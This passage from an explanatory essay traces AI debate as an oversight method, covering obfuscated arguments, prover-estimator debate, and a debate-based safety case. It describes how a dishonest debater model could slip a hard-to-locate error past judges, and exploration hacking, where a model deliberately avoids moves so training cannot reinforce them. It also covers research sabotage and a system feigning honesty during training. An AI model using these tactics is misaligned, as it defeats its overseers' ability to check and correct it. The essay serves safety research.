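*Confirmation bias* (2025) covers a more ordinary situation, in which people see an AI system's answer and know that the system is correct "most of the time, but not all of the time." It compared ways of helping these people in two studies and concluded that meaningful help is hard to provide. The judge in Carro's experiment had no reason to trust one speaker over the other, but a person checking a usually reliable system has a strong and sensible reason to accept its answer, and a critic has to overcome that reason.

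### What these tests could detect

Irving has said that the follow-up experiments had too little statistical power to reveal obfuscated arguments. He is right about sample size. With 128 questions per task, a typical accuracy figure has a margin of error of around plus or minus 8 points. If a dishonest debater used an obfuscated argument in one debate in 20 and won each time, accuracy would fall by at most 5 points, which is within that margin. Carro's percentages imply about 90 people in the main debate group, which gives a margin of about 10 points.

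The designs gave obfuscated arguments little chance to appear, so larger samples would not have solved the problem. Kenton's debaters in 2024 and Carro's were following instructions, and no training had rewarded them for finding a winning dishonest strategy. Carro's debaters were also limited to 300 words each. Elasky's critics and Jiang's cooperating experts were not supposed to deceive anyone. Even if an obfuscated argument had appeared, it would have been counted in the accuracy figures as another wrong verdict. To recognise it, researchers would need to find out whether the honest debater knew there was an error but could not locate it.

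Elasky and colleagues say the concern does not directly apply to their format, because it comes from theory that assumes a different kind of debate. A simpler reason to expect little trouble on their code tasks is that a critic can show that a program is wrong by finding one input on which it fails, without having to locate the faulty line.

The August 2026 training experiment is the closest to a real test. Alice was rewarded for getting solutions past the judge, including wrong ones, and she had many training steps to learn how. If she had learned to hide errors that Bob could not expose, the judge's verdicts should have become less accurate. Their accuracy stayed stable for much longer than it did without Bob. But the judge had to decide only whether the final answer was correct, so Bob could win by working out a different answer and showing why it was right. That is much easier on a competition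 problem than on a question where the only argument for the right answer is long and hard to check.

These studies only partly support Irving's other remark, that current models lose accuracy after a few turns of adversarial exchange. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. Elasky's weakest pairing lost accuracy when the models replied to each other, and Jiang's judges did worse after five turns of debate than after five turns of separate advice. But neither result shows accuracy falling turn by turn, and the extra round in the August experiments helped.

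If Irving is right, the limit matters a great deal for recursion. Jiang used five turns, while Kenton, Elasky and Carro used two or three. If each turn halves the disputed part of an argument, five turns are enough to find one false step among 32. An obfuscated argument with 1,024 steps needs ten turns, even if the honest debater always knows which half to challenge.

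## New protocols against obfuscated arguments, 2023 to 2026

Theorists looked for rules under which debaters would not benefit from obfuscated arguments. Doubly-efficient debate, introduced in November 2023, requires a debater to write out the whole argument so that the opponent can check every step. Prover-estimator debate, introduced in June 2025, lets debaters leave most of the argument unwritten, but an argument loses if small doubts about its parts could overturn it. Both protocols come with proofs, but each proof covers only some kinds of argument.

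### Writing out every step

The 2018 theorem allowed the honest debater an exponential amount of computing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* sets a stricter standard. The honest debater must be able to win with little more work than solving the problem takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments must not grow with the size of the task. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras offer this standard as a mathematical version of the idea that telling the truth should be easier than lying.

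The main example is an AI system that drafts legal contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so someone should check every passage, but no developer can pay lawyers to read a whole contract for each training example. Under the new rules, Alice writes out the contract and her reasons for every passage in steps a person could judge one at a time. Bob reads all of it and picks one step he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step, and whoever was right about it wins.

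If the written-out reasoning has T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, which is roughly 10,000 when T is 1,000. The judge needs a fixed number of human judgments, however large T is. This version relies on cross-examination and on the judge being able to look up single entries in a record too long to read. Without these tools, the debaters have to halve the reasoning repeatedly to reach the disputed step, and the judge has more to read when the calculation uses more memory.

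During training, the debaters must predict what a person would say about every step, but the developer pays people to judge only the disputed step. After training, people no longer take part, and the developer accepts Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

People also disagree with each other, so another version of the protocol has Alice state a probability for each judgment. Suppose a researcher asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves one study out, saying that 75 per cent of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if about 75 per cent of them see the flaw. Small errors in these figures can add up over a long task, so the theorem assumes that the probability of the final result changes by at most K times the largest error in any one figure.

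The number of human judgments grows with K², so for reasoning of a million steps, the saving disappears once K reaches about 1,000. Even when K is 1, the protocol as published requires roughly 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The proof is about how the number of judgments grows, not about keeping the constants small, but anyone who wanted to use the protocol would have to reduce the number of ratings.

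### Why the proof leaves the problem in place

Obfuscated arguments fail under these rules because an honest Bob has time to check every step. But the rules do not help when an argument is too long to write out in full.

Recursion would avoid writing out most of an argument. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, each of which an AI system can judge at once but would need 1,000 smaller steps to justify to a person. Writing everything out would take a million steps. If Alice instead states her 1,000 answers and Bob picks one for her to justify, they need only about 2,000 steps. But Alice may state answers to questions that neither of them can settle. If one answer is wrong and Bob cannot tell which, he has to make her justify them all, which again takes a million steps.

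In 2024 the researchers considered letting Bob test whether Alice could answer such questions. In the RSA-2048 example, she claims to know that none of the ranges in a long list contains a factor. Bob can choose two large primes, multiply them, and ask a fresh copy of Alice the same questions about the product. Because he knows the factors, he can show that her answers are wrong.

But the copy could say that it doesn't know, which counts against Alice only if the two problems are equally hard. Bob also can't always make up a problem with a known answer. In a proof-of-work puzzle, for example, a computer searches for an input that a scrambling function turns into a particular kind of output, and even one solved example is hard to produce. The researchers found no general way around this and turned to a different kind of debate.

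### A debate about probabilities

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, described rules under which Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice is now the prover, who makes the argument, and Bob is the estimator, who says how likely each part of it is to be true. In the July 2026 version of the protocol, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
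2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. She splits the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
4. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
5. A program works out what these new probabilities imply for the original claim and compares that with Bob's earlier figure. If he was off in the direction Alice named, she gains points, and if he was off in the other direction, she loses them.
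6. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate goes back to step 2 with Bob's probability for it.
7. When a subclaim is small enough, the human judge decides whether it is true. Alice's last score depends on how far off Bob was, again in the direction she named.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Later rounds carry more weight, so an error exposed late in the debate outweighs everything before it. Alice also receives a small reward at the start, which is larger when Bob's first probability agrees more closely with her answer.

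An example shows how an honest Alice wins. She supports a true claim with three sound tests, any two of which would be enough to establish it. Bob dishonestly puts the claim at 20 per cent, and Alice says that this is too low. If he then admits that the tests are sound, his figures imply that the claim is certain, and he is penalised for an inconsistency of 80 percentage points. To remain consistent, he has to give at least one test a probability below 47 per cent. Alice picks that test and again says that his figure is too low. Bob faces the same choice in every round, until the judge looks at a small claim that is plainly true and sees that Bob doubted it.

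### Why Bob does not have to find the error

Now suppose Alice is lying and uses an obfuscated argument. She splits a false claim into ten parts, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the earlier rules, Bob had to choose which part to attack, and he had a one in ten chance of picking the false one. Under the new rules, he gives each part a 90 per cent chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false. These estimates are consistent with his earlier statement that the claim is false, so he isn't penalised for inconsistency. Alice then has to pick a part and say whether 90 per cent is too high or too low.

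| The part Alice picks | How often | Her score if she says "too low" | Her score if she says "too high" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | 9 times in 10 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| False | 1 time in 10 | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 |

Whatever Alice says, she gains nothing on average unless she knows something about where the error is that Bob doesn't. If Bob knew it too, he would already have adjusted his probabilities. In the older protocols, an argument stood if nobody could find the flaw. Here, Alice has to find a flaw in Bob's estimates, so an argument that confuses both of them earns her no reward.

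Real arguments will not be this tidy, so the proof has to show that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth. It starts with a Bob who treats every combination of answers as equally likely. If Alice has any method of distinguishing his probabilities from the truth, the next step adjusts them until that method fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that this process ends after a limited number of adjustments. The resulting Bob is a program that consults Alice many times but otherwise does little computation.

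Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each adjustment requires the right answers. It proves that a good enough Bob exists, but not that training will find him. The bound on Bob's size also contains the factor q·2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in a split. This factor is 128 for two parts and about 11 billion for ten, so Alice can offer only a few parts at a time.

The guarantee also holds only on average. A judge may still reward the wrong side in a particular debate, but over many questions Alice earns more by answering correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her latest tactics.

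### The cost of stability

Bob can use doubt against an honest argument too. The protocol prevents this only for arguments that have stability. Suppose the probability that Bob gives to each subclaim is wrong by at most ε. The argument is stable, with a constant ρ, if the resulting error in the main claim is at most

ρ × ε

however Bob combines his doubts. For the three sound tests, any two of which are enough, ρ is 1.5. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that works according to two thirds of the studies on it. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If Bob gives each study a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, he can put the chance that the majority is wrong at no more than 4 per cent.

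When every step has to be right, ρ equals the number of steps. Suppose an honest chain has 1,000 steps and Bob treats the possible errors as independent.

| Bob's probability for each step | What it implies for the conclusion |
| --- | --- |
| 99.99% | 90.5% |
| 99.9% | 36.8% |
| 99.8% | 13.5% |

A judge could not tell these estimates apart by looking at single steps, but the difference between them changes the conclusion from very likely to very unlikely. Bob can deny a true conclusion while being wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point about each step, so Alice has almost nothing to expose. If he claims that no two of the possible errors occur together, a 0.1 per cent chance of error at each step is enough to make the conclusion certainly false.

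Stability also determines how many debates training needs. With ten rounds and three parts to each split, a full argument has 59,049 smallest claims. If all three parts have to be true at every split, training needs on the order of 59,049 debates before it gets a useful signal, no better than letting Bob challenge parts at random. If all three are true but any two would be enough, it needs about 58.

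Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that stability is a natural requirement where human judgments are imprecise, because people should distrust a conclusion that depends on the exact way many rough estimates combine. This seems right for a question about medical evidence, but less so for a legal contract in which one comma can cost millions, or for a mathematical proof. They suggest that debaters could settle mathematical claims with proofs that a computer can check, and use the protocol for the rest.

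An honest prover can make an argument more stable by adding evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that a stable argument exists whenever the smallest claims have enough independent evidence behind them. The method is a kind of majority vote that John von Neumann used to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. But ten studies that share one faulty dataset are not independent evidence, and it is unclear whether a judge could tell the difference.

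Extra evidence also makes an argument longer. Barnes pointed out in the discussion of the post that stability and compactness trade off against each other, and that what matters is how quickly a debate produces evidence about who is lying. Irving agreed that compactness was a requirement and added that Alice must know how to answer the claims she raises. Without this condition, a mathematician could rewrite almost any problem in an algebraic form with plenty of redundant evidence that neither debater could evaluate. The condition also excludes an expert who recognises the right answer from experience but cannot answer the questions that would justify it.

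If an honest Alice has only an unstable argument, she loses, and the developer cannot use what she knows. A dishonest Alice still gains nothing, because that half of the proof does not depend on stability, though it does require Bob to have the same knowledge as Alice. A reader asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob did not. Irving replied that the two are meant to be the same or similar models, and that a much stronger Alice could make arguments Bob could not defend against.

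The main theorem in an earlier version of the work was wrong. It measured stability by the probability of each subclaim given the answers to earlier subclaims, while the corrected theorem uses each subclaim's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now co-authors, found and fixed the error.

### Stable arguments without an opponent

A second debater may not always be necessary if an argument has to be stable anyway. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show how a single AI system can prove its result to a checker when a small share of wrong human judgments would not change the outcome. They sought an alternative because debate assumes two equally able systems, one of which is truthful, and they doubt that developers can count on this.

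Suppose the result would stay the same even if up to 1 per cent of the judgments were wrong. To reach a false result, the AI system would have to misreport more than 1 per cent of them, so random checks would probably catch it. This takes on the order of 100 checks, however many judgments the task involves. Most of the mathematics is about preventing the system from changing its account once it learns which judgments will be checked.

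Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that no single-system method can do this for every task. If the result depends on every judgment being right, the checker has to look at all of them. Doubly-efficient debate can handle such a task because Bob, the opponent, checks every step and points to the one that is wrong. An opponent is therefore most valuable when a single error decides the result and the opponent can find it. In an obfuscated argument the opponent cannot find the deciding error, which helps explain why prover-estimator debate needs stability as well as an opponent.

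Like doubly-efficient debate, the new method requires the AI system to work through the whole task in steps that people could judge. It does not replace recursion when this step-by-step version of the task is too long.

### Barnes's objection and Irving's verdict

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics, but commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the result should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. A judge could always be safe by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. The problem raised in 2020 was how to do this without also losing honest arguments, and she did not think the new protocol solved the examples in the original post.

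She also found the full paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading and believed it would change. The July 2026 version still has that title, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues claimed in their original abstract only to "mitigate" the problem.

Irving agreed with Barnes. Jacob Pfau, who worked with Irving at the UK's AI Security Institute, was less sure. He thought most people who knew about obfuscated arguments should change their minds a good deal on learning that the problem affected only whether true arguments win. How much the theorem should change someone's mind depends on what worried them. Anyone who feared that debate would inevitably train models to give convincing wrong answers has reason to be more hopeful. Barnes and Christiano had wanted models to reveal everything they knew, and for that purpose a method that discards unstable arguments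 is a much smaller advance.

Barnes thought the problem might still be manageable if obfuscated arguments were rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because honest debaters usually have a compact, stable argument available. She thought it was plausible that her general recipe for constructing obfuscated arguments didn't work. She also thought the honest debaters in OpenAI's experiments might have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she thought it was easy to find cases where an honest debater might lack a compact argument. For example, a model that learns to translate between two languages without ever seeing a translated text may know that a translation is right but have no compact argument for it.

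The other possibility was a protocol that could identify when debaters could find a flaw if one existed. In the RSA-2048 example, the debaters can use mathematical concepts to check a lemma quickly, but have no similar shortcut for checking a range of possible factors. A judge who could detect that difference could accept large, unstable arguments that prover-estimator debate has to reject.

Both Barnes and Irving wanted more experiments. Barnes favoured using informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and testing whether they reach the right answer very reliably. Researchers who only try to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin need many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving said that this high standard had set Barnes's OpenAI experiments apart from some of the later ones.

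Pfau proposed asking debaters whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the proof hidden from the judge. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is correct, so checking its steps would not expose the lie. The honest debater would have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use. Pfau did not know what independent evidence would look like on such a question, and this uncertainty would make it a useful test of how often stable arguments exist.

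A year later Irving, one of the protocol's inventors, told 80,000 Hours, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." He thought any method of scalable oversight would probably run into the same problem once models were beyond what people can reliably supervise. He included amplification and constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with AI feedback guided by written principles. A model might be good at producing evidence for a claim and bad at producing the counterevidence, even when the counterevidence should decide the matter. His view is compatible with the theorem, which shows how to avoid rewarding an obfuscated argument but not how to get the right answer when the only honest argument is unstable.

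### A safety case based on debate

Even with a perfect protocol, a developer would have to show more to justify trusting an AI system. Buhl and colleagues set out what else is needed in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, published a month before the protocol. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Their imagined system is slightly better than people at AI research and works inside an AI company. Developers send it a question, and it works for about 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, doing what would take a person one or two weeks. It returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. The main danger is that it sabotages the research with false results.

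| What the developer has to show | Proposed support | What could undermine it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training has made the system good at debate | A proof that strong play needs only realistic computing power, and signs that further training brings little improvement | The system may have avoided strategies that would have won |
| A good debater is right in nearly all cases | A proof that debate gives almost the same result as examining every possible line of argument | Unstable arguments and systematic human error |
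| The system stays honest in use | Continued training on debates about its work | Training that is too infrequent or badly set up |
| The remaining errors cannot cause serious harm | A closed datacentre, regular resets and extra checks on each paper | A few errors may be enough to do great damage |

Training could fail because of exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids certain moves so that training cannot reinforce them. A debater might never use a good counterargument that it would rather people didn't know about. The developer therefore needs an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model is not passing up rewards it could have earned. The developer could stop training Alice and continue training Bob against her. If her reward does not fall much, she was probably not exploration hacking. Another option is to train a separate model to predict how much reward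 further exploration would bring. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to obtain a robust guarantee, but thought this would be easier than detecting whether a model is scheming, because researchers can define a missed reward more precisely.

Good human input is just as important. Random mistakes by judges should even out over many debates, but a debater can learn to exploit a mistake that judges make every time. Developers could test judges on mathematics questions with known answers, but judges who do well on those may not do well on questions whose answers are unknown. In practice, a model would replace the human judges in most debates, and it would have to imitate their judgments faithfully. One reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post imagined judges who always doubt claims that sound negative. Alice could then choose subclaims that make the judges contradict themselves, and Bob would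 lose whether he agreed with the judges or stayed consistent. Irving called systematic bias a big issue. He was especially concerned about AI systems that do safety research, because people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

Buhl and colleagues left a place for evidence of stability but supplied none. They also pointed out that a prover could use the same word in different senses in different subclaims, much as the dishonest debater had done with the iceberg. Cross-examination deals with this trick, but they did not think prover-estimator debate did. In the July 2026 version, a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the final piece of evidence. This holds Alice to one body of evidence, but the proof still assumes that every subclaim has a definite correct answer, and an ambiguous sentence does not have one.

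Continued training is meant to catch a system that changes its behaviour after release. The developer uses debate to evaluate every answer and action, and retrains the system at short intervals. Each finished paper has to pass several more debates. If a false paper had an independent 10 per cent chance of passing each debate, one in 1,000 false papers would pass three. But extra debates would not catch a mistake that the judges always make.

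Buhl and colleagues assume that any remaining errors are the most harmful ones the system could choose. If the system took 10,000 actions between rounds of training and 1 per cent of them were bad, the developer would have to show that 100 bad actions, chosen to work together, could not cause a disaster. The developer could plausibly show this for a closed datacentre that it regularly resets. Where one action could do irreversible damage, retraining would come too late, and the developer would also have to show that the system had not just pretended to be honest during training.

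## What made the return possible

Debate came back in stages that had different causes. Better language models largely explain why debates between models began to work in late 2023. They cannot explain New York University's result with human debaters, which was the earliest good evidence for debates in words. The table lists each possible cause that has a clear date and the first work on debate that relied on it.

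| Possible cause | In place by | First work that relied on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who argue well | Before 2018 | OpenAI's physics debates, 2019 |
| Hard questions about long texts, with checked answers | 2021 | New York University's null results, 2022 |
| Models that can argue about a long story | 2023 | New York University's debates with GPT-4, 2023 |
| Models that can judge a debate | 2023 | Anthropic's training experiment, 2023 |
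| Theory for debaters with limited computing power | 2023 | The safety case sketch, 2025 |

Three of the five arrived in the same year, so the dates alone cannot separate them.

### Models that could argue

The simplest explanation for debate's return is that Khan's group had made the models "good enough at debating," as Julian Michael told Quanta Magazine. The timing supports this. Michael's own group found no benefit from debates between copies of GPT-4 in the summer of 2023, and Khan's group began to get good results that November.

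A debater also has to read the whole story. Michael and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 that could take in 32,000 tokens at once. Khan and colleagues tried to train the older GPT-3.5 as a debater, but it could take in only about 4,000 tokens, and a typical story had 7,000. They therefore cut the stories short for training and tested the model on magazine articles instead. The trained model still argued less persuasively than Claude 2.0, which had no such training.

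But Khan's group got its first good result with the same 32,000-token GPT-4 that had disappointed Michael's group. Its tests with human judges began on 9 November 2023, using only one draft of each argument. Judges were right in at least 86 per cent of the debates and did better than with consultancy. The group switched to GPT-4-Turbo six days later, and accuracy stayed between 86 and 92 per cent in all its later tests with GPT-4 models. Michael and colleagues had suspected that better instructions might improve GPT-4's performance, and these results suggest they were right. The comparison is rough, because the two groups used different judges and questions, and Khan's group had not yet made the consultants' arguments as long as the two debaters' combined.

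The same models failed at other tasks. Before testing debate on stories hidden from the judge, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 debate itself on questions from ten standard test sets, with GPT-4 also judging and nothing hidden from it. Debate beat the simpler methods on only one of the ten. On very hard science questions, the debaters did not know enough to make a persuasive case. Models had become good enough to show results in one kind of experiment, so the choice of experiment mattered as much as the models.

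Quanta's history of debate overstates how important language models were. It describes a 2022 study in which arguments written by language models failed to help people answer questions. This seems to be New York University's study, but professional writers wrote the arguments in that study, so weak models cannot have caused the failure.

### What could have happened in 2020

Michael and colleagues' main finding was that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. This finding came from the two of the study's four conditions that involved only people.

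| Part of the study | What it needed | Possible in 2020? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debates between people | Stories, a website and paid debaters | Yes |
| Consultancy between people | The same, with one adviser | Yes |
| Hard questions with reliable answers | At least eight people to check each question | Yes, but researchers would have had to write the questions |
| GPT-4 as debater or consultant | A model that could read a whole story | No |

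The stories were mostly science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s and were out of copyright. The questions came from *QuALITY*, a dataset that did not exist until 2021, but the study used only a small part of it. Going by the group's averages, its debates between people covered about 107 questions on 54 stories. OpenAI's team had tried questions about hidden texts before it settled on physics, and it could have written that many itself.

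The dataset mattered more for debates between models than for debates between people. Khan's debaters often gave up when they had to defend a wrong answer to a general knowledge question, a problem that didn't arise in 2020, when the debaters were people. A long story contains passages that seem to support either answer, so the models had material to argue from.

Consultancy required no new technology. Michael and colleagues thought of it only in June 2023, four months after they began collecting data, and they list "researcher foresight" among the limits on their work. OpenAI's team had planned a similar comparison in 2019, with a single written explanation that might be wrong.

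The study was slow, though, taking nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results, which the group blamed on the complexity of the design, the software and the logistics. OpenAI's team had looked for any dishonest strategy that could beat an ideal form of debate, and found one. New York University's group asked the more modest question of whether debate between good but imperfect debaters helps a judge more than a single adviser does. A team can answer that question without first solving the obfuscated arguments problem.

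Better models may still have helped motivate the human study. Michael and colleagues wrote that AI systems might soon argue well enough for debate to become important in training them, and they used skilled people as stand-ins for those systems. Someone could have made the same argument in 2020, but with much less reason to expect such systems soon.

### The price of a debate

Debates became far cheaper once models could replace people. In the May 2026 experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a debate between models cost 0.3 to 5.9 cents, so a run of nearly 1,000 debates cost $3 to $58.

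The studies with people give clearer figures for time than for cost. The judges in Khan's study gave 6,476 verdicts in a little over 1,000 hours, or about nine minutes each. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people took about 11 minutes for each of 448 debates. At the $30 an hour that OpenAI offered honest debaters in 2020, a verdict would cost about $5. If two human debaters also spent an hour each on reading and writing, their time would add $60 at the same rate.

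| Who argues | Who judges | Approximate cost of one debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | A person | $65 |
| Models | A person | $5, plus the cost of the models |
| Models | A model | $0.003 to $0.059 |

On these assumptions, a debate between people costs at least 1,000 times as much as one between models. The model prices are from 2026, for tasks without a long story to read, so Khan's debates two years earlier would have cost more. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also reports $1,973 in payments and platform fees, or $4.40 per debate. That is close to the estimate for a human judge, but the figure is listed under "Participant Selection Cost" and may not cover the judging.

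New York University's 154 debates between people would have cost about $10,000 at $65 each, not counting the researchers' time or the software. OpenAI could easily have paid that in 2020, so cost does not explain why nobody had already run such a study.

Some of the later experiments were possible only with models. To find out whether more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate, Khan and colleagues had 20 model debaters play four matches each. Every match covered 291 questions twice, with the sides swapped, for a total of about 23,000 debates. New York University's group, which used human debaters, completed 413 sessions in seven months. At that rate, the tournament would have taken more than 30 years. Each of the strongest model debaters also wrote 16 drafts of every argument, which few people would agree to do.

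Khan and colleagues could also give model judges the same questions repeatedly, because a model keeps no memory of earlier debates. A person who has judged one question about a story already knows part of the plot, so the researchers could use each story only once with their human judges. That left them 200 suitable questions for all their human experiments. Training by self-play depends even more on cheap judges, because every practice debate needs a verdict.

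Models became useful as judges and as debaters at about the same time. Khan and colleagues advised researchers not to use a judge weaker than GPT-4-Turbo, because GPT-3.5 and Claude had given them confusing results and were easily misled by trivial points. In his October 2024 talk, Michael said that models were still not very good at either judging or debating, and that training with debate would probably need a lot of human feedback. Cheap model judges had made large experiments possible, but researchers still needed people to check whether the verdicts were reliable.

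### The people who carried the idea

Most of the experiments up to 2024 involved some of the same few people. Samuel Bowman co-authored New York University's two papers reporting null results, its study of debates between people, and Khan's study, and he also worked at Anthropic. Michael and his colleague David Rein gave Khan's group technical advice. Khan led that group from University College London, and only four of its ten members listed Anthropic as an employer, though Quanta calls it Anthropic's group.

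The groups shared data as well as advice. New York University's debates between people were slow and expensive to run, but Khan and colleagues reused the transcripts in their cheaper debates between models. They showed the transcripts to their AI judges as examples, and four examples raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about 6 percentage points.

Former OpenAI researchers also stayed in contact with people working on debate. Michael and colleagues thank Irving, Christiano and Barnes for comments on a draft, and Khan credits Barnes with "formative discussions" over several years, although she had stopped working on debate by early 2021. These acknowledgements don't show that the later work depended on this contact. The 2018 paper was public and its idea is easy to explain, so someone else might have tried it once models could argue. By 2026 researchers elsewhere, such as Elasky and Nakasako at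 Palaestra Research, were also running debates.

Google DeepMind was the third group involved in the return to debate, after New York University and Anthropic. Irving had led its scalable alignment team, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues there published a comparison of debate with other methods on nine tasks in July 2024. Quanta reported that debate "always led to more accuracy" in this study, which made debate's recovery look more complete than it was. Michael said that the same study had found no benefit on questions where nothing was hidden from the judge. The two accounts differ because they used different baselines. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but it seldom beat direct answering when nothing was hidden.

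### A more urgent need

The researchers who went back to debate in 2022 and 2023 were preparing for models that would be too capable for people to supervise, as Irving and colleagues had been in 2018. Their experiments suggest that models were not yet that capable, at least for questions about stories. Michael's judges usually caught GPT-4 when it was a dishonest consultant, and people deceived them much better than GPT-4 did. Researchers had to hide the story from the judge to give the debaters any advantage.

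By 2026 the need was more practical. Elasky and colleagues point out that developers have no automatic way to check a model's work in areas like creative writing or experimental design. They rely on ratings from experts, which are expensive and often out of date once the model changes, or on ratings from other models, which can be unreliable and easy to exploit. Debate might produce better ratings without taking more expert time. This explains why the 2026 experiments tested debate as a source of training rewards, while those of 2023 and early 2024 mostly tested it as a way to help a judge answer a question.

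Urgency had a clearer effect on where people chose to work. Irving left Google DeepMind for the British government's AI Safety Institute in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving explains that safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI itself, and that researchers had known about many of the unsolved problems for years. He still expected many safety methods to work if there was enough time, and he thought governments could help to provide it. (The institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025.)

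### What the theory was good for

New theory came too late to start the revival. Doubly-efficient debate appeared in November 2023, the same month as New York University's results and about a year after the pilots. The experiments also did not use its rules. Khan's judges read the whole debate, whereas in the theory the judge decides a single disputed step. Khan and colleagues welcomed the finding that the simpler method already helped.

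The theory was more useful to the British government. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) described how the institute's new alignment team planned to start from the claim that an AI system is safe to use, split it into smaller claims, and turn each into a theorem to prove or a test to run. The institute could then fund many outside researchers to work on the pieces at the same time.

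Debate was the team's main example. To show that debate makes a system safe, researchers must show that honesty is the best strategy under the rules and that training has led the system to adopt it. Theory like Brown-Cohen's addresses the first claim, and Pfau presented the protocol that became prover-estimator debate as work in progress. The second claim requires a way to rule out exploration hacking. One suggestion was to use singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn, to design a test that makes small changes to a trained model's weights. If the model's performance held up, researchers would have more reason to think that training had really finished.

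The team needed a method with enough mathematics behind it to be broken into well-defined problems, and debate had more than most. The team did not need an experiment showing that debate had worked on a task beyond human ability. Pfau said that another scalable oversight method could replace debate in the plan and most of the problems to solve would stay the same.

### Government money and a new organisation

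The early experiments relied on ordinary research funding. Michael and colleagues thank the philanthropists Eric and Wendy Schmidt, the foundation Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation. OpenAI also gave them free use of GPT-4. A British research council, a university scholarship and several AI safety organisations supported Khan's group, which also had free access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Without the companies' help, the researchers could not have run debates between the best models.

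The UK institute's alignment team later ran the Alignment Project, a much larger research fund of £30 million. In 2026 Irving left the institute with Pfau, Alex Holness-Tofts and others from the team to start a non-profit research organisation. They joined with Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory to AI safety. The new organisation launched as Sequent and soon changed its name to Resolution.

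Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Of this, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how many people Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, and it plans to spend heavily on AI systems that can do some of the research.

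Debate is only one part of what this money will fund. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Resolution would begin with learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas (the characters that models adopt), agent foundations (the theory of what it means to be a rational agent) and philosophy. Debate belongs to scalable oversight, where researchers will divide their attention between it, amplification and other methods. The founders do not expect every area to succeed and admit that all of them might fail.

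They put these subjects in one organisation partly because of a weakness in debate. The rules may make honesty the best strategy, but the method is useless if training never leads a model to it. Learning theory might show which strategies training can reach. Irving also expects automation to help theory more than experiments, because a computer can check a proof. But he and the other founders are not confident that automated research will work in time. Choosing which theorems to prove takes judgment. Models still have worse judgment than the best researchers, and mistakes of judgment can be very hard to catch.

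The grant is therefore weak evidence that debate works. It shows that a large funder trusts this group of researchers and wants more theoretical work on AI safety. Irving's move isn't much evidence about debate either, because he told 80,000 Hours that he left the institute for family reasons. Funding on this scale cannot have caused the revival, since it arrived more than two years after the first good results. It may greatly affect future work, especially on problems that small teams have not solved, such as obfuscated arguments.

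### Debate at the AI companies

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both trained models with debate in experiments, Anthropic on questions about stories and DeepMind on mathematics. Neither experiment shows that a company has used debate to train a model it released to the public.

In 2026 Irving gave 80,000 Hours his best guess at how the leading companies plan to keep advanced models safe. They would train models to have a good character, use some form of scalable oversight in which models help to supervise themselves, and monitor the results closely. He did not say that any of them used debate. He believed that since OpenAI's o1 model, companies had been rewarding models according to another model's verdict on their work, but he could not be certain because he had not worked at one of the companies in that period. Debate is supposed to improve on this arrangement, which has a model as judge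 but no opponent.

Michael explained in his 2024 talk why a company might hesitate to invest in debate. He thought it would need about as much investment as companies had already put into RLHF before it could compete, and that it was hard to reduce the risk by trying it on a small scale first. There was also little research on how to reward a model when both debaters are wrong, as often happens with hard questions. Irving said that safety methods that work may be slower and more expensive than ones that don't, which gives a company in a race with others a reason to choose the cheaper kind. He thought a method that made development 2 to 10 times slower might be usable if governments arranged a temporary pause.

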